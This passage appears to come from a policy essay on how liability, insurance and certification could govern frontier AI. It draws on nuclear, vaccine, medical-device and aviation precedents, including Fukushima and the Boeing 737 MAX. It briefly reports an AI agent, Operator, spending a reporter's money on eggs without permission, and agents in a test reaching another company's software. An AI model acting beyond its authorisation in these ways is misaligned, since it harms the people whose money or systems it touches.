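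The government would set the fee by regularly surveying experts, including the developers. It would pay more for answers that were more common than the respondents had predicted. This method is intended to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee and having mostly independent respondents. The revenue could pay for safety research, and the government would add the most money to projects that many developers supported.

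Paying experts can make them more honest, but it can't give them knowledge that nobody has. If the experts believed the risk was ten times smaller than it was, the fee would be $100 million and the public would carry the rest of the risk. Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing. Still, a yearly survey would probably give more consistent estimates than separate juries, each deciding after a different accident.

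Rules about who pays after an accident cannot deter a harm that leaves nobody able to sue. If an AI system killed everyone or destroyed the courts, nobody could collect compensation from the developer, its insurer or the government. Punitive damages for earlier accidents and fees for training could still discourage the company, but only if somebody had recognised the danger and set them high enough. A company that expected to earn more than the fee could pay it and carry on. To rule out such a risk, a government would need the power to forbid training or releasing the system.

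## Whether official approval should limit liability

A government that can forbid the release of a model must also decide how much its approval should limit the developer's liability. If an authority tests and approves a model that later injures someone, the developer will argue that it did everything the authority asked. The victim will reply that the authority missed the danger and that approval does not make the injury any less serious.

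### When rules work better than lawsuits

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) names four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. These factors lead to different conclusions for a chatbot that gives one user harmful medical advice than for a frontier model that helps somebody start an epidemic.

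A company usually understands its own product better than officials do. This is an argument for liability, because the threat of damages gives the company a reason to use what it knows. The chatbot's developer can study how it answers medical questions, but no authority could write a rule for every conversation. In the epidemic case, the developer knows the model best, but government scientists may know more about which pathogens are dangerous and who is trying to obtain them.

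A large developer can afford to compensate one patient harmed by a chatbot's advice, but not the victims of a trillion-dollar disaster. The patient is also more likely to sue, because they know which chatbot gave the advice and may have a copy of the conversation. After an epidemic, investigators may never learn that the attacker used a model.

Lawsuits cost nothing until somebody is hurt, whereas an authority must pay to test harmless models as well as dangerous ones. But lawsuits are expensive once they start. Ball cites an estimate that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in US tort cases. Even so, occasional lawsuits over medical advice are probably cheaper than official checks on every kind of answer. To prevent epidemics, however, the authority would have to test only a few companies' models. If the tests cost $200 million a year and halved a 0.1 percent annual risk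 of $1 trillion in harm, they would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year.

The four factors favour liability for the chatbot and regulation for the epidemic. But the same model could cause both harms, so its developer may need to face both liability and regulation. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell finds that using the two together is generally best. Neither is enough alone, because regulators lack information about the risk, and companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay.

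An invented example shows how liability can make up for what regulators don't know. Ten developers could each run an extra test for $5 million. The test would prevent $1 million of expected harm at each of nine developers and $20 million at the tenth, which trains its model on virology data. An authority that can't tell the developers apart won't require the test, because ten tests would cost $50 million and prevent only $29 million of expected harm. The tenth developer knows its own risk, so it will run the test anyway if it would have to pay for the harm. If official approval protects it from lawsuits, it has no financial reason to run the test.

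### Scherer's two-track scheme

A legislature can give approval no effect in court, let the developer use it as evidence of care, apply a lighter liability rule to approved models, or grant their developers immunity. Evidence of care helps a developer under negligence but not under full strict liability.

Scherer proposes a lighter rule in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, under which an agency could certify AI systems but could not ban them. An applicant would have to hand over the system's complete source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. A person harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence. If the system was uncertified, every company that developed, distributed, sold or operated it would be strictly liable, and the victim could collect the full damages from any of them.

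In the earlier example, a company could earn $15 million from a model that would cost $10 million to test. If the agency certified the tested model, the company would make $5 million. If the company ran the test but didn't apply for a certificate, it would lose $3 million under strict liability. The certificate is therefore worth $8 million to the company, which equals the expected harm that the public would bear instead.

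Scherer partly addresses the problem of developers that can't pay. If all the companies behind a certified system are insolvent, a victim who has proved negligence could claim the unpaid damages from a fund run by the agency. The agency would also have to publish a report whenever a lawsuit showed that a certified system was negligently designed. These reports would help other developers avoid the same mistake and would embarrass an agency that certified carelessly.

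Updates would cause frequent disputes. Before trial, the court would decide whether the system still matched a certified version and, if not, who had changed it. Companies responsible for the system before the change would keep the lighter liability rule, while those responsible afterwards would face strict liability. If a review took three months and a developer updated its model every week, the public version would be about 13 updates ahead of the certified one. Scherer suggests a faster procedure for new versions, but a small update can still introduce a serious fault.

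Tests before certification would be exempt from strict liability if they followed the agency's rules, which might forbid networked computers. OpenAI's July test would probably have broken such a rule, because the agents could reach software on the company's internal network. Hugging Face might then have had a strict liability claim. The exemption is a sensible way to protect safety research, since it depends on how well the tester isolates the model.

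### Private certification and SB 813

Ball would give certified developers immunity, but only from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. Certification would be voluntary. Private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers and audit them every year. A developer would lose its protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also remain liable for its own use of a model, so Ball's scheme would not have protected OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face.

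Ball argues that AI will become a foundation for other activities, like electricity or the telephone network. A pensioner defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company. But a phone company only carries the fraudster's words, whereas a model may write them, and its developer can often train it to refuse.

The immunity Ball proposes would also block claims by strangers who never chose the model. Many people harmed by misuse are in this group, and the economic case for liability is strongest for them. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for ARI, Haykel (2025) suggests a narrower option that would bar claims by customers who chose to use a certified agent but let outsiders sue. Haykel also suggests the option of capping the damages a certified developer could owe.

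To discourage developers from choosing lenient certifiers, Ball proposes that the government revoke a negligent certifier's licence. Every company the certifier had approved would then lose its protection. But in a discussion on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball acknowledges that a state would do this only if the harm were quite bad, because the consequences for the state would be so serious. A government would therefore probably tolerate a certifier that was only slightly lax.

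California considered a much broader immunity in SB 813. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself, and Ball was a fellow there. Under the March 2025 version, certification would have been a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, *SB 813* (2025), gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from either the company or the software's developer.

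After this criticism, the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which the victim could rebut with evidence. This would have changed little in an ordinary negligence case, where the victim has to prove carelessness anyway.

Governor Newsom signed a still weaker version on 9 September 2026. Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. The law does not require developers to be audited. OpenAI supported the bill, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed it and warned that the state might favour particular testing methods too early, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

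The final law protects victims well but gives developers little new reason to hire an auditor. The Consumer Attorneys of California had already pointed out that courts can consider whether a company followed safety standards.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025), introduced in June of that year, would grant AI developers immunity in return for disclosure, without any official approval. The immunity would cover errors that an AI product makes while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. The developer would have to publish technical documents about the product, explain its known limitations to professionals, and update this information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new way the product fails. A developer that missed this deadline would lose immunity for later harm that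 the delay caused, and a reckless developer would have no immunity.

The bill relies on professionals to catch errors. A doctor can compare a suggested dose with other sources, and a patient can sue a careless doctor. But if the error was hard to spot and the doctor acted reasonably, the patient could not recover damages from the doctor, or from a developer who had been careless but not reckless.

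The table applies the proposals to two cases, one in which a doctor uses a dosing tool and one in which a criminal uses the same model to poison somebody. Its entries are based on the assumption that ordinary negligence law applies unless a proposal changes it.

| Would the developer have to pay? | Wrong dose despite reasonable care | Wrong dose because of carelessness | Poisoning that reasonable safeguards would have prevented |
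|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer, certified | No | Yes | Probably |
| Scherer, uncertified | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Ball, certified | No | Yes | No |
| SB 813, March 2025, certified | No | No | No |
| SB 813 as enacted, audited | No | Yes | Probably |
| RISE Act, with the required disclosures | No | No | Probably |

### Medical devices, drugs and vaccines

US medical law already uses several of these designs. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment. The FDA had approved the catheter through its strictest procedure, and a federal statute prevents states from adding their own safety requirements for such devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that the statute barred the family's claims about the catheter's design and label. Patients can still sue under state law if a manufacturer has broken the FDA's rules.

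The FDA spent an average of about 1,200 hours on each device under its strictest procedure, according to figures the Court cited. It spent about 20 hours on a device that only had to be similar to one already on sale, and this quicker clearance usually doesn't block lawsuits over the design. Protection from lawsuits therefore depends partly on how thoroughly the agency has examined the device.

Drug companies have less protection. Diana Levine lost part of an arm when an anti-nausea drug entered an artery during an injection. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but a jury found the warning inadequate and awarded her $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced because of an earlier settlement. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let the verdict stand because the statute on prescription drugs contained no similar ban on state requirements and the manufacturer could have strengthened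 its warning without waiting for the FDA. The Court added that manufacturers know more than the agency about their drugs, especially once patients are using them, and that lawsuits can uncover unknown hazards.

A frontier model is more like Levine's drug than Riegel's catheter, because its developer learns about new dangers from millions of users and can change the model within days. Protection like Medtronic's could let a developer keep relying on an approval after learning that the tests missed a danger. Such protection would be especially hard to justify if a short-staffed authority had examined the model for only a few days.

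Congress created the vaccine injury fund along with the 1986 liability shield, and the fund replaces most lawsuits with compensation. Before suing a manufacturer, a family must file a claim against the government in a federal court. If a child develops a listed injury within a set time after vaccination, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. The family does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for each disease it protects against.

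Haykel reports that the fund has paid more than $4 billion. Ball cites an estimate that about 85 percent of the money in such schemes reaches victims, a much larger share than in tort cases. But every manufacturer pays the same tax per dose, however careful it is, so the fund is better at compensating people than at encouraging safety.

An AI fund could work for common, modest losses, such as unauthorised purchases by an agent. Listing the injuries in advance would be harder than for vaccines, because doctors know far more about vaccine side effects than anybody knows about how AI agents can fail. A fund of this size also could not cover a catastrophe, since the $4 billion paid over several decades is 0.4 percent of the trillion dollars in the earlier example.

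### Certainty and incentives

The best argument for protection is that a developer can't know before a release what juries will later consider reasonable. Ball notes that juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left many businesses, from vaccine manufacturers to day-care providers, unable to afford insurance. Jurors also see the person a product injured but not the people it helped. The Supreme Court made this point in *Riegel*, and Scherer makes it about AI. Before the release, an expert agency can consider both the people a product might injure and those it might help, and tell the developer what it must do.

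Protection from liability can also give companies a reason to accept tests that the law doesn't require. In the invented example, Scherer's certificate is worth $8 million to the developer. But this argument is much weaker if approval is compulsory, as it would be under the MONITOR Act. A developer that can't release a model without approval already has a strong reason to submit to testing.

One argument against limiting liability is that an approval can quickly become outdated. Haykel warns that advances in AI can make safeguards obsolete within weeks or months. OpenAI cleared its agent Operator for a limited release, but the agent still spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission.

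A participant in the Hyperdimensional discussion doubted that any existing safety assessment was good enough to support a certificate. Ball agreed, but said this was less true than a year earlier. Another participant, who works in mortgage finance, pointed out that US law protects lenders from many claims if a loan meets certain requirements, including limits on fees and on the borrower's debt relative to income. A regulator can check those numbers from the loan documents, which is much easier than testing an AI agent.

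Immunity also weakens the incentive to improve safety after approval. A certified developer, like the tenth developer in the example, may skip a precaution that only it knows is worthwhile. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, companies using certified systems might also avoid looking for faults, because a court might treat harm from a fault they found and ignored as intentional and deny them immunity.

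Finally, immunity gives a company a much stronger incentive to influence its regulator. If approval removes $200 million a year in expected damages, the company could spend almost that much each year lobbying for an easy test and still save money. It would gain much less from an easy test if approval were only evidence of care.

The law should therefore treat compulsory approval only as evidence. In a voluntary system, Scherer's lighter rule is better than immunity, because careless developers still have to pay. The protection should cover only the dangers that the authority tested. A developer whose model passed a test for help with biological weapons should not be able to use that result in a lawsuit over hacking. The protection should end if the developer learns of a serious new danger and doesn't act promptly. The RISE Act's 30-day deadline is a useful start, but an agent that can break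 into other companies' computers could do a lot of damage in a month.

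## The nuclear precedent

A nuclear power plant needs a licence, but its owner is still liable for accidents. In the United States, the law limits how much the owner has to pay. Supporters of strict liability for AI often cite this arrangement, and *Catastrophic Liability* calls civilian nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI.

### The parts of the bargain

In 1957 American electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors without protection from ruinous lawsuits, and insurers had no accident record to base prices on. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Insurers offered $60 million of cover for each plant. Congress then passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government money and capped liability at the total of $560 million, or 8 percent of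 the estimated worst-case property damage.

Most countries with nuclear power have since adopted some version of this bargain. The operator is strictly liable for an accident. The law channels claims to the operator, so victims don't have to find out whose valve failed, and a company that sells a $50,000 valve doesn't need billions of dollars of insurance. The operator must carry insurance, and in return many countries cap what it owes, which leaves the public with much of the risk of the largest accidents. Public money may cover some of the harm above the cap.

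In the United States, state law decides whether a nuclear operator is liable. Companies give up the defence that they were careful only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Victims can also sue a supplier, but the plant's liability cover pays on the supplier's behalf. Lawyers call this economic channelling. Under legal channelling, which is common in other countries, the supplier is not liable.

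### A claim under the Price-Anderson Act

Suppose an accident at an American reactor does $40 billion of damage to the people, homes and farms around it. A family that has to leave can't claim on its home insurance, because all US property policies exclude nuclear accidents. The family would instead claim from American Nuclear Insurers, the only insurance pool that covers this liability.

The plant's own policy pays first, up to $500 million. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* describes this as a lifetime limit for each site, so an earlier claim would leave less for later ones. The average premium was about $1.5 million per site in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

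Next, the owners of all large reactors in the country share the cost equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls this layer a self-insurance system for the industry. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.58 billion for an accident at another company's plant. If a court finds that the claims may exceed both layers, each owner pays up to 5 percent more.

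| Source of money | Maximum | Damage still unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's own policy | $0.5 billion | $39.5 billion |
| Owners of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion | $24.5 billion |
| The 5 percent surcharge | $0.8 billion | $23.7 billion |
| Congress | Not fixed | Depends on Congress |

Owners pay the $15 billion after the accident. Federal rules limit the payments to about $25 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years. Once payments pass 15 percent of the available money, a federal court must approve a plan that sets out whom to pay first. Congress has promised only to decide whether victims need more help with the last $23.7 billion. It has extended the Act until the end of 2065.

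### The Paris and Vienna conventions

Two international agreements deal with nuclear accidents that cross borders. Most members of the Paris Convention of 1960 are in western Europe. The Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to all countries and has many members in eastern Europe and Latin America. Both make the operator strictly liable and use legal channelling. Under both, the courts of the country where the accident happened normally hear every claim, so a French victim of an accident in Belgium would sue in Belgium.

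The Paris and Vienna systems differ mainly in funding. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes three layers in the Paris system, with €700 million from the operator, €500 million from the plant's host government, and €300 million from the member countries together. The two public layers come from a supplementary agreement. The original Vienna Convention required operators to cover only $5 million, valued in gold. A 1997 revision raised this to roughly $400 million for the countries that accepted it, but created no shared fund like the Paris one.

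The United States belongs to neither convention, but it has joined a separate agreement that would add about $57 million in compensation after a large American accident, according to the NRC.

These treaties protect only people whose governments have joined them. In 1986, when fallout from Chernobyl contaminated farms across Europe, the Soviet Union belonged to neither treaty, and it paid nothing to farmers abroad. Two years later, governments agreed on a protocol that lets victims covered by one treaty claim under the other.

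### Three Mile Island

The Price-Anderson Act had its most important test in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers were ready to pay by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and settled a class action over economic losses. The NRC puts the total at about $71 million, including legal costs. The first layer of insurance covered up to $140 million at the time, so other reactor owners paid nothing.

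Claims about illness went much less smoothly. About 2,000 people claimed that radiation had harmed them, and in 1996 a federal judge rejected ten test cases because the plaintiffs had too little evidence that they had received a harmful dose. The last lawsuit did not end until 2003. The NRC had also decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so defendants kept their usual defences.

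The accident shows that compulsory insurance can get money to people quickly when their losses are easy to prove. It is poor evidence of how such insurance would work in a catastrophe, because very little radiation escaped.

### Fukushima

When a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japanese law made the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), strictly liable without limit but required only ¥120 billion of financial cover. The law exempts operators from liability for exceptionally grave natural disasters, but the government decided not to apply the exemption. In 2016 a Tokyo court rejected a suit by about 3,800 people against the suppliers General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, because the law channelled all liability to the operator.

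By March 2026 Tepco had paid ¥11.68 trillion, almost a hundred times the required cover. Japan's Board of Audit expects the total to keep growing, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). Tepco's estimate of the total rose from ¥12.3 trillion in 2021 to ¥13.8 trillion in 2026.

The government supplied nearly all of the money. It gave a state-backed body bonds worth up to ¥15.4 trillion, which the body cashes when Tepco needs money to pay victims. Tepco was still announcing new assistance from this body on 25 November 2026. The body is supposed to repay the state from three main sources: yearly contributions from all of Japan's nuclear operators, extra contributions from Tepco, and the sale of the body's Tepco shares. The other operators pay about ¥127 billion a year, although the accident did not happen at their plants.

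The auditors calculate that repayment will end in the 2050 financial year if everything happens as planned. The plan assumes that the shares will sell for ¥1,500 each, but their average price in the 2025 financial year was ¥615. If the share price and Tepco's extra contributions do not change, repayment will last until 2065. Neither date accounts for interest, which the general budget pays and which now comes to about ¥102 billion a year.

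Unlimited liability therefore gave victims a right to full compensation, but the state had to supply the money. At 2025 exchange rates, Tepco's payments come to about $80 billion, roughly five times what the whole American pool could raise. After an accident of that size in the United States, victims would depend on Congress for most of their compensation.

Many victims also had to go to court to establish how much they were owed. Japan's Supreme Court made eight more appeal judgments final on 22 January 2026, according to the science ministry's list of cases (MEXT, *今回御報告する訴訟の一覧*, 2026). In September an Osaka court awarded about ¥90 million to 103 of 221 plaintiffs, an average of less than ¥900,000 each (Jiji Press, *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*, 2026). The court found the government not liable, following a 2022 Supreme Court ruling that the accident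 might well have happened even if officials had ordered precautions.

More than 40 Tepco shareholders sued the company's former executives in 2012, and in 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of the executives to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion. No individual could have paid more than a tiny part of that. According to TerraDaily, the sum was meant to cover dismantling the reactors, compensation and cleanup.

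The Tokyo High Court reversed the award on 6 June 2025. The judges held that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami, although a 2002 government assessment had warned of a very large one, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The judgment published by the Courts of Japan also dismissed the shareholders' appeal, which had raised their demand to ¥23.4 trillion. One of their lawyers complained that nobody could ever be liable under this reasoning, since earthquakes and tsunamis remain impossible to predict. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* reports that the shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court. Three months before the High Court's decision, the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittal of two former executives on criminal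 charges, according to CNIC's *News Watch*.

The same tsunami thus left Tepco owing trillions of yen under strict liability, and its executives owing nothing under a rule that required fault.

### How large is the subsidy in the American cap?

Economists count the cap as a subsidy, because reactor owners don't pay for the expected harm above it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell calculated in 1990 that the subsidy was worth about $22 million a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. For 95 reactors, these estimates would total between $57 million and about $2 billion a year, not adjusted for inflation.

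The estimates differ so much because no American accident has come near the cap, so economists have to infer the chance and cost of a very rare event. In a hypothetical case, if a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing $60 billion of harm above the cap, the subsidy is $600,000 per year. If the chance is instead 1 in 10,000 and the excess harm is $220 billion, the subsidy is $22 million per year. The cap has also changed over the years, and a higher cap means a smaller subsidy.

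Even without a cap, a utility would go bankrupt long before it had paid $200 billion, and the public would bear much of the loss. The cap therefore shifts to the public only the losses that the utility could otherwise have paid.

### Promoting an industry and policing it

After 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted civilian nuclear power and decided whether each reactor was safe enough to operate. A strict safety decision could delay the industry that the same commissioners were supposed to build up. In public hearings in 1972, some of the AEC's own experts testified that they doubted its standards for emergency cooling systems, which are supposed to stop the fuel from melting if a pipe breaks.

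Congress split the AEC in 1974. The NRC took over licensing and inspection in January 1975, and a separate research agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over promotion. The AI bills of 2026 would bring back part of the old conflict between regulating an industry and promoting it, because they would put the new authority in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business.

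People still disagree about whether the NRC made reactors safer or mainly made them expensive. Its critics point out that it approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, while costs rose steeply. Companies also pay for the time the NRC's professional staff spend on them, at $337 an hour in 2026, so a review that takes 10,000 hours costs about $3.4 million. The NRC has now set fixed caps on these fees under a presidential order to reform the commission, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*.

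But utilities had started cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and interest rates rose. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that "soft" factors such as supervision of workers accounted for more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules caused some of this extra work, though the study found they explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings.

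The safety record is good, with no meltdown at an American power reactor since 1979, but the NRC is only partly responsible. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares what it learns. In one case Trout cites, a utility ignored warnings, INPO passed them to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive lost the job. The record is therefore better evidence for inspection in general than for any particular NRC rule. We also can't tell from it whether cheaper rules would have worked as well.

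### What international inspectors can and cannot do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the facility's records, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to notice quickly if enough material for a bomb has gone missing. The agency takes that amount to be 8 kilograms for plutonium.

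In 1991 inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The agency therefore drew up an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and lets them collect dust to test for traces of undeclared work. The protocol applies only to countries that accept it.

The agency has no police and can't force its way into a building. If a government refuses access, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. In 1993 North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites. It expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later. The inspections had helped to reveal the weapons program, but only other governments could have stopped it.

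The IAEA has even less power over safety. It publishes standards and sends experts to review plants, usually at a government's invitation. It can't close a dangerous reactor, and it couldn't have ordered Tepco to build a higher sea wall at Fukushima.

### Trout's version for AI

Trout would apply most of the liability bargain to frontier developers. A developer would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or the target, such as critical infrastructure. If a model shut down a hospital's power supply, the hospital could claim only from the developer, not from the cloud company or the business that deployed the model.

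Channelling would help insurers as well as victims. If five companies each had to insure against the same accident, insurers would have to set money aside for five policies. With one liable company, they could use all of that money to back a single larger policy. Trout expects insurers to pool their money, as nuclear insurers do, and thinks a pool would inspect developers more strictly because developers couldn't switch to a more lenient insurer.

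Trout adds that the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, since they hesitate least. An insurer would charge them a definite premium before anything went wrong.

The argument for a cap is less convincing. Trout writes that raising it far above about $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful and would only reduce activity. But Shavell favors strict liability partly because it reduces activity that isn't worth its risk. The better reason for a cap is that developers couldn't pay more anyway. Tran also asks why the public should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, doesn't clearly provide a public good.

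### How far the comparison holds

The American pool can raise $15 billion because it can collect $158 million for each of 95 reactors. Five leading AI developers paying the same amount each would raise $790 million. To raise $15 billion, each would have to pay $3 billion, which the largest could afford. Sharing the cost would also give them a reason to watch one another, as the utilities do through INPO. But AI developers compete for customers and guard their methods, whereas most utilities had local monopolies when they founded INPO and so lost no customers by sharing what they knew.

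Plutonium is a physical material that inspectors can weigh, and a country that gives some away has less of it. A model's weights are a file. Someone can give away or steal a copy and leave the original in place, so counting the remaining copies would not reveal a theft. The chips that train models are physical and easier to count, but companies use the same chips for harmless work.

Engineers know that reactor fuel melts if it loses its cooling, and they can calculate how much radioactive material a reactor contains, so the 1957 study could estimate a worst case without any record of accidents. Nobody can calculate a similar upper limit on the harm an AI model could cause, and *Catastrophic Liability* accepts that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. Insurers' prices reflect this difference. The average annual premium for a nuclear site is about 0.3 percent of the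 policy limit, while the insurers Trout interviewed would charge an AI developer 6 to 10 percent. But nuclear insurance also began without an accident record, so the lack of one is a reason to start with modest cover rather than to give up on insurance.

*Harm at a distance.* Fallout can cross borders, but it is usually heaviest near the plant, and officials can measure it to find out who needs help. An AI agent in California can damage a hospital in Kenya as easily as one in Los Angeles. Nuclear claims go to the courts where the accident happened, a rule that works because reactors have fixed locations. Tran describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is legally unsettled.

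Tran treats nuclear accidents as relatively simple risks, because the victims and the place are known even if the effects last for decades. The nuclear bargain was designed only for accidents of this kind. AI can cause them too, but it can also cause sudden crises in many countries at once and slow damage that nobody can trace to one event.

Channelling all liability to one company works for a reactor because that company controls it. It could work equally well for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. But once the developer publishes the weights, thousands of people may run copies, and making the developer exclusively liable would shield from liability someone who deliberately removed the safeguards.

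Theft is easier to handle. Under the original Vienna Convention, an operator could remain liable for stolen nuclear material for up to 20 years after the theft. A similar rule for AI would give developers a strong reason to protect their models' weights. But while a government may recover stolen plutonium, it could never be sure that it had found every copy of a stolen model.

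## The aviation precedent

Far more aircraft have crashed than reactors have melted down, so regulators and courts have had many more chances to learn which rules work. Like a reactor, an airliner needs official approval. But aviation law does not place all liability for an accident on one company, and it treats passengers differently from people on the ground.

### How an aircraft design wins approval

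The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and its *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. A start-up that wants to sell an electric air taxi, for example, briefs the FAA and applies for certification. The FAA then sets the certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. If existing rules don't cover a novel feature, the FAA can write special conditions for it. The FAA can also grant exemptions or accept a different safety measure that protects people equally well.

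The company next writes plans that specify which test, analysis, inspection or simulation will show that it meets each rule. The FAA reviews these plans, audits the factory, inspects prototypes and oversees flight tests. If the design passes, the FAA approves it by issuing a type certificate. The company also needs a production certificate, which requires showing that it can build every copy to that design.

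Each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, according to the National Academies. If a dangerous fault appears in service, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive requiring owners to correct it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, has concluded that safety-critical systems must be reassessed continually after certification, with data from actual flights.

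The FAA's numerical standard for the worst failures is about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test a prototype for that long, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of its parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours (an invented figure), two independent sensors will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has too few engineers to check every detail of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. These employees know the design well, but the manufacturer pays them and profits from a quick approval.

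Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX exposed the weakness of this arrangement. The crashes, of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people in all. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is a report by the committee's Democratic staff, who had about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others.

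The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both accidents that sensor gave false readings. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the pilots lost control.

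Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly correct any MCAS software error. Federal guidance assumed they would react within four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session a Boeing test pilot took more than ten and called the result "catastrophic". Four of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In 2013 one of them agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it a "new function" might require more certification work and pilot training. In 2015 these employees also asked whether one faulty sensor could cause such an error, but Boeing did not change the design in response.

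Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds in March 2016. Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about the change agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

In a Boeing survey that year, 39 percent of respondents who acted for the FAA said they had perceived "undue pressure". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. Bringing all the checks back inside the FAA would therefore not have been enough.

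The report is partisan and acknowledges concerns about the airlines' maintenance, but its central evidence comes from Boeing's own records. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If so, the regulations let a manufacturer rely on a dangerous assumption about how pilots behave.

The FAA approved the 737 MAX by amending a certificate that dated from 1967. It also excused Boeing from installing a modern crew-alerting system, partly because of the cost. AI developers will want similar treatment when they modify an approved model. Amending an existing approval saves work if the change is small, but a new part can interact dangerously with an old one even if each seems safe by itself.

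The FAA had the power to ground the MAX after the first crash. It estimated then that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a software fix. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, in Ethiopia. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and gave the FAA more control over who acts on its behalf.

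The independent verifiers in the AI bills would not be the developer's employees, which is an improvement on Boeing's arrangement. But verifiers can't act on alarming test results they never see, so developers should have to disclose them.

### Investigation without blame

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, requires accident investigators to aim only at preventing further accidents. They do not decide who is to blame or who should pay. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, so it can criticise the agency that approved the aircraft. The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them.

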